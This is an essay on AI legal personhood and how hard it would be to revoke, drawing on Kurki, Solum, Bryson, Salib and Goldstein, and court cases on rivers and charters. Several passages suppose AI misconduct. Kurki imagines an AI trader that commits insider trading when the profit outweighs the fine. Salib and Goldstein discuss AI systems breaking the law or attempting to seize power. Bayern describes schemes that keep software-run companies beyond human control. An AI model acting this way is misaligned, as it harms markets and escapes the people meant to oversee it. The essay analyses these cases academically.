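# Legal personhood for AI and whether it can be reversed

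## What legal personhood is and how it can be divided

Legal personhood is the status of being recognized by a legal system as a holder of rights and duties. Every human being has it from birth under modern human rights law. A limited company has it too, so it can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe a fine in its own name rather than its shareholders' names. Legal scholars have argued over whether an AI system could or should have the same status since 1992, when the American law professor Lawrence Solum published an article on the subject. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they cause.

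A legislature can grant AI systems all or part of legal personhood, or it can pass a statute that forbids anyone to recognise them as persons. Either decision might look wrong ten years later, so it matters how hard each would be to undo. That depends largely on what the status consists of. If it is a bundle of separate powers and protections, lawmakers can repeal some and keep others, whereas they could only keep or abolish a single all-or-nothing status.

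### Who counts as a legal person

Lawyers usually define a legal person as a subject of rights and duties. They call human beings natural persons, and companies, foundations and states artificial persons. The word "natural" is slightly misleading. Visa Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that human beings also owe their legal personhood to legal decisions, and that past legal systems withheld it from slaves and took parts of it away from prisoners.

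States have also given legal personality to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Ships are a partial case. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies in a country that will not cooperate, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. The court can arrest the ship and, if the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, sell it or its cargo to pay the judgment.

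New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person by statute in 2017, for different reasons. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care, and the statute gave that relationship a form that the country's courts could work with. Treating the ship or the river as a legal person didn't require anyone to believe it was conscious.

Legal personhood therefore differs from moral personhood. Philosophers call a being a moral person if it can act on moral reasons, or sometimes if it simply matters morally for its own sake. A slave was a moral person whom courts refused to treat as a legal one. A shipping company is a legal person, but few people think that liquidating it wrongs anyone except perhaps its creditors and staff. The natural-law philosopher John Finnis does not accept so sharp a separation. He holds that law exists for the sake of persons, and that judges should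 fit their legal categories to a true account of who the persons are.

The reasons for granting legal personhood divide along a similar line. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, separates instrumental reasons, which concern how useful the grant is to others, from inherent ones, which concern what the entity deserves. Companies became legal persons for instrumental reasons, so that investors could pool capital and limit their risk, while slavery was abolished for inherent ones. Arguments for AI personhood often mix the two, starting with gaps in liability law and ending with the claim that some machines seem too human to be denied it. Chesterman thinks neither kind of reason is strong enough yet. In his view, most legal systems could grant AI personhood, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

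Chesterman uses this distinction to ask whether to grant personhood, but it also matters for revoking it. A legislature that made AI systems persons for convenience can end the arrangement when it is no longer convenient, without wronging anyone who was not relying on it. If the legislature acted because the systems were owed the status, however, they are still owed it when it becomes inconvenient.

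### Kurki's Bundle Theory

The usual definition of a legal person is based on rights and duties. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, calls this the Orthodox View and rejects it. Some lawyers require a right or a duty, some require both, and some require only the legal capacity to hold them. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen identified the person with the rights and duties themselves. Requiring both rights and duties would exclude infants, who are legal persons but bear no duties. A New York court still relied on that version in 2014, when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person.

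Kurki's main argument against the looser versions of the definition depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, a being has a right when somebody else's duty serves its interests. On the will theory, it has a right when it can choose to enforce or waive somebody else's duty. An ordinary animal-cruelty statute gives people a duty that serves the animal's interest in not suffering, so on the interest theory the animal has a right. Slaves in the American South had similar protections. They could also appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right even on the will theory. If one right were enough for personhood, animals would be legal persons today and slaves would have been legal persons then. Lawyers generally believe neither, so Kurki concludes that the definition should be rejected.

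The argument can be no stronger than those starting beliefs. *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu, 2021) examines the role of values in Kurki's choice of them.

Kurki proposes replacing the Orthodox View with the Bundle Theory, which treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. He models this on how many property theorists analyse ownership. He calls each separable part of personhood an incident.

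| Group | Incident | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Fundamental protections | Strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity |
| Passive | Special rights | Others can owe the holder something in particular, for example under a contract |
| Passive | Capacity to own property | Assets can belong to the holder |
| Passive | Freedom from ownership | Nobody can own the holder |
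| Passive | Remedies | Standing in court, the status of a crime victim, and compensation for harm |
| Active | Legal competences | The holder can make contracts and run its own affairs without a representative |
| Active | Onerous personhood | Courts can hold the holder responsible under criminal law, tort law and the like |

A legal person has a large number of these incidents but need not have them all, and Kurki accepts that the boundary is fuzzy. Some beings fit neither of the traditional categories, person and thing. A medieval outlaw, for example, had lost the protection of the law, but nobody could own him.

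An infant has only the passive incidents of legal personhood, while an adult of sound mind also has the active ones. The infant can own a house and be the victim of a crime, but a guardian has to manage the house and bring any lawsuit. The adult can do these things alone and is legally responsible for the consequences. Most children are between the two. They make some decisions themselves, but a guardian supervises or can overrule them. Kurki calls this dependent personhood and calls the adult's status independent personhood.

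The AI chapter of Kurki's 2019 book also relies heavily on the concept of a legal platform, a set of rights and duties that go together under one name. If Mary founds a one-woman company, she has two platforms, "Mary" and "Mary Inc." The rights and duties within a platform are linked, so Mary can lose her house over a bad contract she signed in her own name. Creditors of Mary Inc. normally cannot take the house, because it belongs to a different platform. Kurki treats Mary Inc. as a second platform for Mary rather than a second person, so nobody loses legal personhood when she winds the company up.

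### What an AI system would need

That chapter, Kurki (2019), *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, examines which incidents of legal personhood people would want for which purpose, and identifies three settings in which the question comes up. It takes no side on whether AI systems should be persons.

One is ultimate value, meaning that some AI systems might matter for their own sake. Such a system would need passive incidents, especially the fundamental protections, though any of the others could become relevant. It could even be a purely passive person, like an infant. Kurki thinks that an AI system without ultimate value could not, because it could be a person only through its ability to bear duties or manage a legal platform.

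Kurki tests this with an imaginary statute. Suppose that people come to believe household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots have ultimate value, they hold a right under the interest theory. The Act has then created a new class of legal persons, according to the version of the Orthodox View that requires only one right. Kurki doubts this, because the robots would be roughly where animals are now. They would be protected against cruelty, but their owners could still sell them or switch them off. The robots would probably become legal persons if the legislature also ended the ownership of robots and gave them wide protections of the kind humans have, so that trying to shut one down would lead to a charge of attempted homicide.

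A later legislature that repealed the welfare act would remove one protection, much as amending an animal welfare law does, but repealing the stronger law would turn beings whom the courts had treated as possible homicide victims back into property.

When the aim is to hold an AI system responsible, the important incident is onerous personhood. If the system is to pay damages, it must also be able to own property. Kurki imagines an AI trader that compares the likely fine for insider trading with the likely profit and goes ahead. A large enough fine would deter it, and so would the threat of being disabled. Kurki notes that this threat would work even if the system did not fear death, as long as it had goals it could not reach while switched off. A legislature could also impose duties on AI systems without granting them any other incident of personhood. Slave states in the American South did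 this when they prosecuted slaves for crimes while treating them as property for most other purposes.

The incidents of legal personhood that are useful in commerce are special rights, ownership and legal competences. Kurki thinks it matters little whether the system understands what a contract is, provided that its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing one.

Lawyers usually think of an AI system as a tool, a representative or a person. Kurki replaces these three categories with two scales. Separateness measures how far the legal platform that the AI runs is cut off from its owner's. Independency measures how far the AI can act without anyone having the power to supervise or cancel what it does. A bank's trading software is at the bottom of both scales, since it trades with the bank's money and every trade binds the bank. Kurki later added a scale for responsibility,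 which runs from treating every act of the AI as its owner's act to holding the AI answerable in virtually all cases.

Roman law had an arrangement that falls in the middle of the separateness scale. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund the slave used to trade and make contracts. The master was liable only up to the fund's value and could take the fund back at will. Kurki thinks a bank that set up a subsidiary for an AI to run would create a modern peculium. The AI might make every trading decision without interference, but the bank could end the arrangement whenever it liked. For that reason, Kurki calls the subsidiary an extension of the bank's personhood and declines to call the AI a person.

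The American law professor Shawn Bayern has devised a scheme that would go further. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraws. The model statute that Bayern discusses lets a company exist without members for ninety days, and he reads that limit as a default that the founder can waive. The company would continue indefinitely with no human members. Kurki does not vouch for this reading of US law, but agrees that if the scheme worked, the AI would be a legal person.

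Kurki therefore distinguishes a person from a mere extension of somebody else partly by whether an owner can privately revoke the arrangement. A legislature's power to change the law does not rule out personhood, because legislatures also have that power over companies with many shareholders, which Kurki counts as persons. A new statute could still apply to an AI that had escaped its owner's control in the way Bayern describes.

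Kurki also explains how an AI with no interests of its own could hold rights. For example, an AI might run a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript. Debts to the foundation would be owed to the AI as its administrator, for the sake of a project that humans thought worth setting up. These rights are attached to the role, so if the foundation's rules replace the AI with a newer model every five years, the rights pass to the new model. If an AI went wrong and pursued ends that harmed everybody, including its creator, Kurki would still classify it as a legal person for as long as courts enforced its contracts, but thinks the legal system would probably be making a moral error in allowing this.

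### Whether the parts stay apart

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a more flexible version of the bundle idea. They describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity and some owed to it, and want lawmakers to assemble a different bundle for each job. One of their phrases for the result is "sanctionability without suffrage". They base this on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that a community can give someone the right to use land without the right to sell it.

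Their main case is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and then harms somebody. They would treat it like the ship. The agent would need an address, either an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that a court could find it and seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. An AI that a family or community had come to regard as an ancestor might need something more like the river's bundle, which consists largely of duties that other people owe the river.

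Leibo and colleagues say that their position resembles Kurki's but puts more stress on how far the bundle can change, and they expect future communities to revise it. The two positions also differ more deeply, because Leibo and colleagues think a community's recognition is all there is to being a person, whereas Kurki thinks some things cannot be legal persons whatever a parliament declares. He gives the absurd example of a particular sip of coffee, and has argued that rivers are doubtful candidates too, since it is unclear whether anything can be good or bad for a river.

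The parts of a divided legal status may not stay separate once courts and businesses begin to use them, and several of Kurki's observations support this worry. Some incidents of legal personhood depend on others. To make AI systems pay compensation, a legislature has to let them own property and take part in transactions, which extends a liability law into commerce. Ownership tends to bring standing in court, because an owner needs some way to defend the property. Kurki also describes categories such as "natural person" and "limited liability company" as "inference tickets" because they let a lawyer infer a whole package of rights and duties without checking each one. If a statute called AI systems electronic persons, lawyers could ask whether every other statute that mentions "persons" now covers them.

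In the United States, courts treat companies as persons under the Constitution for some purposes, and companies have some constitutional rights. Kurki, who admits he is generalising heavily, says that companies in Europe typically fall outside fundamental rights law. This difference suggests that the additional rights companies gain depend more on constitutions and judges than on the idea of a person. The parts of legal personhood were also separated under slavery. American courts held slaves responsible for crimes for generations without giving them the rest of legal personhood, so a legal system can keep the parts separate if enough people want it to.

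On this evidence, legal personhood is most likely to spread among liability, property, contracts and standing, because these hardly work alone. Its extension from there to a right to life looks much less likely, since no commercial purpose requires one. Chesterman still takes the risk seriously, warning that convenient legal fictions can harden into absurdities. One option he lists is a statute reserving personality for humans and their institutions, partly to prevent "judicial drift". Another would let AI systems act on behalf of humans in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.

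In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), Fasel argues that Kurki's Bundle Theory is more complicated than it needs to be. A simpler rule, that legal persons are those who hold *fundamental* rights, gives the same answers about animals, slaves, infants and companies. Under this rule, the Robot Welfare Act would not make robots legal persons, since a ban on gratuitous cruelty is not a fundamental right. Fasel also objects that Kurki has only one bundle. Kurki justifies this on the ground that the incidents are functionally connected in Western legal systems, but Fasel replies that he never explains what the function is. It may be better to speak of several personhoods, such as one for contract law and another for habeas corpus, which resemble each other without all sharing any single feature. Fasel cites a 2020 decision in which the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the Civil Code's definition of a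 person does not govern every area of Swiss law, and so did not rule out a citizens' initiative for primate rights.

In his 2023 book, Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is simpler and has clearer boundaries, and mentions Fasel's version of it as an attempt to keep that simplicity. As a compromise, he proposes that anything holding a right or a duty is a legal *subject*, perhaps only within one field of law, while a legal *person* holds a large part of the bundle. Fasel had already objected to that distinction because lawyers in continental Europe use the two terms as synonyms. In *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, Siltala (2021) asks what anyone needs the concept of legal personhood for.

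The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences. If Fasel is right that there are several personhoods, a legislature can give AI systems one of them and later remove it with little effect on the others. If Kurki is right that the incidents are connected, removing one may make others unusable. For example, an AI that can no longer own property can no longer pay damages, even if the statute that makes it liable is still in force.

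### Permission and feasibility

Whether a decision about personhood can be reversed depends partly on who has the legal power to reverse it and whether a constitution or treaty prevents them from doing so. Kurki notes that a modern Western state could not take natural personhood away from human beings without breaching its human rights obligations. Companies have no such protection for their existence, and AI systems would have it only if somebody gave it to them.

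The other question is whether the change is feasible once people have arranged their affairs around the existing rule. An AI-run company might hold assets, owe wages and have hundreds of outstanding contracts when a legislature decides to revoke its personhood. Even if the legislature has full power to do so, it still has to settle who takes on the debts. Chesterman's observation that the circle of legal personality "rarely shrinks" is evidence about feasibility, since it describes what legal systems have tended to do, but it leaves open what they are allowed to do.

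## Solum's two tests and the accountability objection

Lawmakers who want to revoke an AI system's legal personhood will have to address the reasons it was granted. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, distinguished two possible reasons. An AI system might be good enough at a job that only legal persons may hold, or it might have the kind of mind that constitutions protect. He tested each with a thought experiment.

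At the time, philosophers were arguing over whether a computer could think. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to replace that question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. John Searle replied with the "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese follows an English rule book and answers Chinese messages so well that people outside believe the room understands them. Solum hoped moving the dispute into a courtroom would force both sides to say what practical difference the answer made.

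### An AI as trustee

A trustee manages property for a beneficiary, on terms written by the settlor, the person who created the trust. Solum imagines software taking over this work in three stages. At first it buys shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later it invests better than people do, so settlors tell their trustees to follow its advice. The human now signs papers for thousands of trusts and does little else unless somebody sues. Finally a settlor names the program itself as trustee, perhaps to save the human's fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

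American law already lets companies and governments act as trustees, so a trustee does not have to be human. But humans run companies and governments, and Solum considers two reasons why a court might still refuse to let a program serve as a trustee.

One objection is that the program could not answer for its mistakes. A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program has no money. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. However, insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and no court can jail a program. Solum's answer to this problem depends on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is deterrence, a program that cannot steal needs none, which makes it a better trustee than a person. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson, it is unclear what punishing a program would mean. Solum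 leaves this unresolved, but points out that companies raise the same puzzle and are still legal persons.

The other reason is that trustees need judgment. Solum's example, from a standard summary of American trust law, is a settlor who directs the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, which a revolution then makes worthless. A program might keep buying them anyway. Trustees must also be fair between beneficiaries, for example when one needs income now and another will inherit the capital, and they must know when to settle a lawsuit.

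A carefully written trust could avoid many of these decisions or hand them to a human substitute. But Solum found no category of limited-purpose trustee in American law, so anyone allowed to run a simple trust may also run the most complicated one. Either AI systems must become good enough for the general job, or lawmakers must create a narrower one. Even then, Solum would not accept a program that could not handle an unexpected lawsuit involving the trust.

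Solum finds it odd to call the human substitute the real trustee all along, as an objector might, when that person has never had anything to do with the trust. If a human did have to step in, people would say that the AI was the trustee until, say, June 7 and then a human took over.

Competence decides whether an AI can serve as a trustee, because beneficiaries need sound investments and prompt payments, and the trustee can provide both without having feelings. Solum therefore says that asking about the program's inner life "is simply not a useful question in this context". Searle's Chinese Room argument doesn't rule out an AI trustee either, since the person in the room gives perfectly good answers without understanding Chinese.

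Although Solum does not say so, a status that depends on competence should be fairly easy to end in an individual case. Courts already remove human trustees who do the job badly, and the trust continues under a successor.

### An AI that claims constitutional rights

Solum's other case takes place further in the future, when AI systems manage factories, write novels and talk with people all day. One of them goes to court and argues that nobody may own it, because the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery. Solum asks whether a court should protect the AI for its own sake. He sets aside reasons for granting AI systems constitutional rights that have nothing to do with the systems themselves, such as the useful information that free speech for AI might give human listeners.

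Here the AI's inner life does matter, because rights of this kind protect a being's own ends. Solum thinks that a being has ends only if it is self-conscious and can experience its life as good or bad. The Amendment would therefore have nothing to protect in an AI that was a brilliant trustee but had no experiences.

The most direct objection to giving an AI constitutional rights is that it is not human. Solum admits that pointing to companies, which have such rights, proves little, because a company's rights may simply stand in for those of its shareholders. He feels strongly that denying rights to a being with every other quality of a person, just because its biology differs, resembles the reasoning of slave owners. But he concedes that he cannot refute someone who thinks morality covers only humans. He responds to the worry that AI persons might take over by saying that, in that case,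 people should not build them.

Other critics would say that the AI lacks something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings, interests, free will or intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Solum rejects the arguments from souls and interests because they rely on religious or philosophical views that citizens of a pluralist society do not share. For the rest, he imagines the trial, where the AI testifies that it is conscious and the owner's lawyer says that it is a machine that only acts as if it were. The AI's lawyer answers that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either. Solum expects the jurors to rely heavily on their experience with AI systems outside the courtroom. But he accepts that behavior is not conclusive, because science might one day explain how consciousness arises and show that a particular system only imitates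 it.

Solum also considers the objection that AIs belong to the people who make them. He traces it to John Locke, who held that people own the products of their labor. This seems to imply that parents own their children, which Locke avoided by saying that God, not their fathers, gives children life. That answer doesn't apply to AIs, because people do make them. But Solum thinks the objection still fails, because scientists who assembled a human being from raw chemicals would not own that human being. Whether an AI can be property therefore depends on whether it is a person, and calling it property cannot settle that question.

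### What Solum says about changing course

Solum does not decide the constitutional case. Our ideas about personhood come from dealing with ordinary humans, and he thinks they give little guidance about other cases. He concludes that nobody can answer the question "until our form of life gives the question urgency". By then people would have everyday experience of capable AI systems, and perhaps a good theory of how minds work. His advice is about when to decide, so it doesn't help a legislature that has already decided too early.

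Solum comes closer to that problem in two passages. In the first, he assumes for the sake of argument that makers own their AI systems, and observes that "slaves can be emancipated". A system that is refused personhood while it is property can therefore be granted it later. In the second, he imagines that people build AI systems that seem conscious, get used to treating them as persons, and then discover that the consciousness was only a clever simulation. He expects them to be shocked, and thinks the discovery would probably settle whether the systems were conscious.

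Solum does not say what should then happen to the systems' property, contracts or lawsuits, who should decide, or how much proof they would need. He offers no account of how personhood would be withdrawn, but his argument implies that the discovery would remove the reason for giving such a system constitutional rights. The system could still serve as a trustee, because that role never depended on consciousness.

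### The European proposal and its critics

European politicians treated the question as a problem of liability. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that the European Parliament made its request about electronic persons on February 16, 2017, in a resolution called "Civil Law Rules on Robotics". The new status was only one of the solutions Parliament wanted the Commission to consider. The resolution was not binding, and its language was cautious. An earlier draft had said that growing autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, but in the final text Parliament only raised this as a question.

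The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant responded the same year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accept that a legislature could create electronic persons. They see legal personhood as a useful fiction that a legal system can apply to anything if doing so serves the system's purposes. Like Kurki, they think lawmakers can divide legal personhood into parts.

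They add that legal rights and duties may have little effect in practice unless someone can enforce them. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. Without the second provision, the right would have been useless. In 2011 private citizens relied on it to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed. With the United Nations, the difficulty is enforcing duties. The International Court of Justice held in the 1940s that the organization could bring claims against states, but people it harms still have no reliable way to sue it.

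Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore treat whether to create electronic persons as a practical question that depends on what law is for. They think law should advance the material interests of the legal persons it recognizes and enforce any sufficiently weighty moral rights and duties. If equally weighty moral rights of humans and other entities conflict, they think law should favor the humans. They admit that this preference is speciesism.

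They see no moral need to make robots legal persons. No widely accepted test shows that current robots have moral rights, and nobody has to build robots that do have them. That leaves the interests of existing persons, which they think electronic personhood would threaten. People could use robots to avoid liability, and robots could cause harm for which nobody would be held accountable.

### The International Tin Council

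Their main evidence about liability shields is the case of the International Tin Council, an organization with its own legal personality. A group of states set it up and used it to try to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts while the plan seemed to be working, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay them.

The creditors could not sue the Council in the English courts, and it had nothing to pay them with anyway, so they sued the member states. In October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them. Their contracts were with the Council, and the states were not parties. The judges found no helpful precedent, no general principle of English law that made the members liable, and no plausible evidence of such a rule in international law. Unless the states chose to pay voluntarily, the creditors could not get their money.

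The creditors wanted the court to pierce the veil, which means disregarding a separate legal person and holding those behind it liable. Courts can do this to companies but seldom do. The American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared veil piercing to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". In 1926 an international tribunal looked past the legal form of the Cayuga tribe to deal with its members directly, but the treaty required that tribunal to apply principles of fairness. The Tin Council judges had no such instruction. A legislature that creates electronic persons should specify in the statute when their owners must pay, rather than leave the matter to judges.

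Even that rule would fail if no human was directing the robot. Somebody would have to represent it in court. Its maker could put money in an account for it, but the account might be empty by the time a victim won. When a human cannot pay, the law has other responses, from an apology to prison. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think these are unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective with a robot.

The insurance Solum suggests would meet part of this objection. An insurer still has to pay when the robot's own account is empty, and a statute could make insurance a condition of legal personhood. Insurance would help less with deliberate harm, which the insurer might refuse to cover.

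### From accountability to a permanent refusal

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might make it possible to hold robots to account, but they still conclude that purely synthetic entities should "never become persons, either in law or fact". Their argument does not support "never". If personhood is a flexible tool, and the objection to giving it to robots is that nobody could enforce the robots' duties, then the objection holds only until someone finds a way to enforce them. Since their paper was published, some US states have passed statutes against AI personhood.

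Their case also does not depend on a grant of personhood being hard to undo. An electronic person that could harm people without compensating them would be a bad idea even if parliament could abolish it the next day, because abolishing it would not compensate anyone it had already harmed.

A large group of AI experts opposed the European proposal, telling the Commission in an open letter that legal personhood for robots was inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". In October 2020 Parliament reversed its earlier suggestion in a resolution on civil liability, which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The reversal was easy because the 2017 resolution had not created any electronic persons, so Parliament had no contracts to unwind or creditors to satisfy.

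### Giving AI systems something to lose

In a later blog post, Bryson put the accountability objection more strongly. Law keeps order mainly by deterring wrongdoing with penalties, and no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system. A programmer can easily make a system say it does not want to go to jail, but cannot give it a human's dread of losing social status and years of a short life. Whoever lets a system run autonomously should therefore pay the fine or serve the sentence. Bryson would also require developers to document how they built and trained the system and to log its decisions, so that courts have evidence.

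Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems need some rights before they can be held accountable. They expect companies to build systems that pursue their own long-term goals, including goals humans do not share. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it. A system that already expects this has little more to lose by breaking the law. If it could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, courts could fine it in proportion to the offense or ban it from certain kinds of business, as they disbar a dishonest lawyer.

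Salib and Goldstein support this with game theory. In one simplified version, with illustrative payoffs, humans and an AI can trade for three rounds. Each round of honest trade earns both sides 4 points, so they finish with 12 each. Either side can instead try to destroy the other at the start. An attacker earns 10 points if the other side trades and 2 if it also attacks. A side that trades and is attacked gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help by showing AI systems that humans intend to trade.

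This argument answers Bryson's objection only for systems with lasting goals that money or computing power would serve. Such a system would not need to dread prison, just as Kurki's insider-trading AI did not need to fear death. The argument is a much weaker answer to the problem of liability shields, because an owner could still set up an electronic person with few assets and let it take the risks, as the states did with the Tin Council.

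Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, but they say the best objection is that an early grant "might create a point of no return". AI systems would by then be part of everyday economic life, and people might find it hard to agree to get rid of them. Salib and Goldstein reply that the need to do so would probably follow something frightening, such as a failed attempt to seize power, after which people would unite quickly. Overriding the rights would also be morally easier if lawmakers had granted them for human safety. This reply is plausible for a sudden disaster, but less so if the harm builds up slowly while many people make money from dealing with AI-owned businesses.

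Salib and Goldstein's proposal also has an internal tension. They doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would keep the peace, partly because AI systems could not trust humans to keep honoring it. They find contract and property rights more credible because both sides keep gaining from trade. But if a legislature can easily revoke those rights, an AI has less reason to count on future trade, and so less reason to behave. A narrower power to revoke them would weaken that incentive less. They suggest that the law could keep recognizing an AI's rights only as long as the AI does not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

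### Less personhood for more autonomy

The legal scholar Nadia Banteka examined 53 American cases on what makes an artificial entity a legal person. Courts relied on a statute in 47 percent of them and on the entity's right to sue and be sued in 40 percent. Autonomy came up in only 2 percent. Banteka notes that relying on the right to sue is circular, because entities normally get that right from being legal persons. The courts' reliance on statutes suggests that legislatures have most of the power to create new legal persons, and presumably to abolish them.

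Banteka treats autonomy as a reason to restrict AI personhood, whereas many scholars treat it as a reason to grant it. The forum post *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, which misspells her name, quotes her central claim that the more autonomous, aware or intentional AI systems become, "the more restrictive the legal system should be" in granting them rights and obligations. This fits the accountability objection well, because a simple system usually has an owner whom a court can reach, while a highly autonomous one may not. But her approach would deny rights to the systems that Salib and Goldstein most want to have them, and Solum's trustee would become less eligible as it learned to work without supervision.

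Banteka's proposal is about granting personhood, but AI systems change after lawmakers classify them. Suppose a system already owns property and has contracts with hundreds of customers when its developer releases a more autonomous version. To apply the scale consistently, the legislature would have to take away some of the system's rights, and do so again after each major upgrade.

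## Withdrawing legal personhood after it has been granted

How lawmakers can take legal personhood away from an AI system depends on how the system got it. If a legislature granted it by ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal the statute. If a court granted it, the losing side can appeal, and the legislature can usually override the ruling with a new law. But if the court relied on the constitution, only a later court or a constitutional amendment can undo the grant. An AI system might also get most of the practical powers of a legal person through existing company law, in which case there is no specific grant to repeal.

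In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor predict that courts will hesitate to make AI systems legal persons without a statute. They think judges might do so only after AI systems had long exercised rights and filled social roles, as companies had. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, expects judges to face the question anyway and sees the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as one possible route to personhood. If the Supreme Court took that route, Congress could not reverse the decision with an ordinary law.

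Novelli and colleagues identify only one formal grant of legal personhood to a machine, and it was symbolic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but this had no concrete effect on the enforcement of rights. Saudi Arabia could probably revoke the citizenship easily, since nobody's money or legal position seems to depend on it.

### The Ganges and Yamuna rulings

A court in India gave two rivers a more serious form of legal personhood, and a higher court suspended it within four months. On March 20, 2017, the Uttarakhand High Court declared in *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017) that the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries were legal persons, with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". The judges reasoned by analogy, citing earlier cases (summarized by SCC Online) which held that a Hindu idol is a legal entity that can own property.

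On March 30 the same court extended the status to glaciers, lakes, forests, waterfalls and air, as the India Environment Portal's *Order of the Uttarakhand High Court regarding glaciers, rivers, streams, forests, grasslands* (2017) records.

The state government appealed the first ruling. It argued that nobody knew who would have to compensate flood victims, and that the rivers also flow through other states, Bar and Bench reported. The High Court had treated the rivers as minors with guardians, and the government feared that flood victims could sue those guardians, according to Down To Earth's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities*.

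When the appeal, *State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017), came before the Supreme Court of India on July 7, the judges suspended the ruling in a single sentence, which Krishna (2017) quotes in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities*. This was an interim stay, which applies only while an appeal continues, so the Court had not finally decided that rivers cannot be persons.

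The High Court's ruling had been in force for only 109 days, which left little time for the rivers to acquire property or for anyone to lend against it. Withdrawing personhood from an AI system that had been trading for ten years would be harder, because by then it could have property and creditors.

### The Dartmouth College charter

The US Constitution once prevented a state from changing a legal person it wanted to control. In 1769, the British crown granted a charter to the trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. After independence, the state legislature altered the charter without the trustees' consent. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) recounts how the old trustees rejected the new board and the college split into two rival institutions, each with its own students and faculty.

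The trustees sued, and on February 2, 1819, the US Supreme Court ruled for them in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, holding that the charter was a contract. The Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts", so New Hampshire could not alter the charter on its own. Chief Justice John Marshall noted that the founders had applied for the charter, promised large contributions and handed over property in reliance on it.

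Another judge, Joseph Story, suggested how states could avoid this problem. In a passage that Open Textbooks quotes, he wrote that if a legislature wants the power to alter a charter, "it must be reserved in the grant". States soon began writing such reservation clauses into charters. Many also put a general one in their constitutions or statutes, as Page explains in *The Law Of Contracts*. Because the clause becomes part of the contract, a state that uses it is doing what the contract allows, according to Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*.

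Levy notes in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* that the Supreme Court has never overruled the Dartmouth College doctrine. But in 1934 the Court held that every contract is subject to existing laws and to the state's essential powers, as Levy explains in *Reserved Police Power*. A state may therefore have some power to change a charter even without a reservation clause.

The Dartmouth College doctrine might not cover AI personhood. A statute that made every AI system of a certain kind a legal person would look less like a contract than the Dartmouth charter did, because nobody would have applied for the status or promised anything in return. The constitutional ban on impairing contracts also applies only to states, not to Congress. Even if the doctrine did apply, a state could avoid it by including a reservation clause in the statute, which would let the state end the status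 but not necessarily take what the AI systems owned.

### Companies controlled by software

A different problem arises when software controls a legal person without being one. In Shawn Bayern's scheme, a founder sets up a company that follows a software system's decisions, transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to it, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. The software can use the company to buy a house or hire a lawyer.

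The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not allow a company to continue without members, partly because some statutes define a company as an organization of one or more persons. Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible* (2019) that definitions do not override a statute's operative rules, and that Virginia explicitly allows a company to start without members.

Bayern also offers ways around an unfavorable ruling. The founder could create two companies that own each other. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote in favor, so the software would stay in control.

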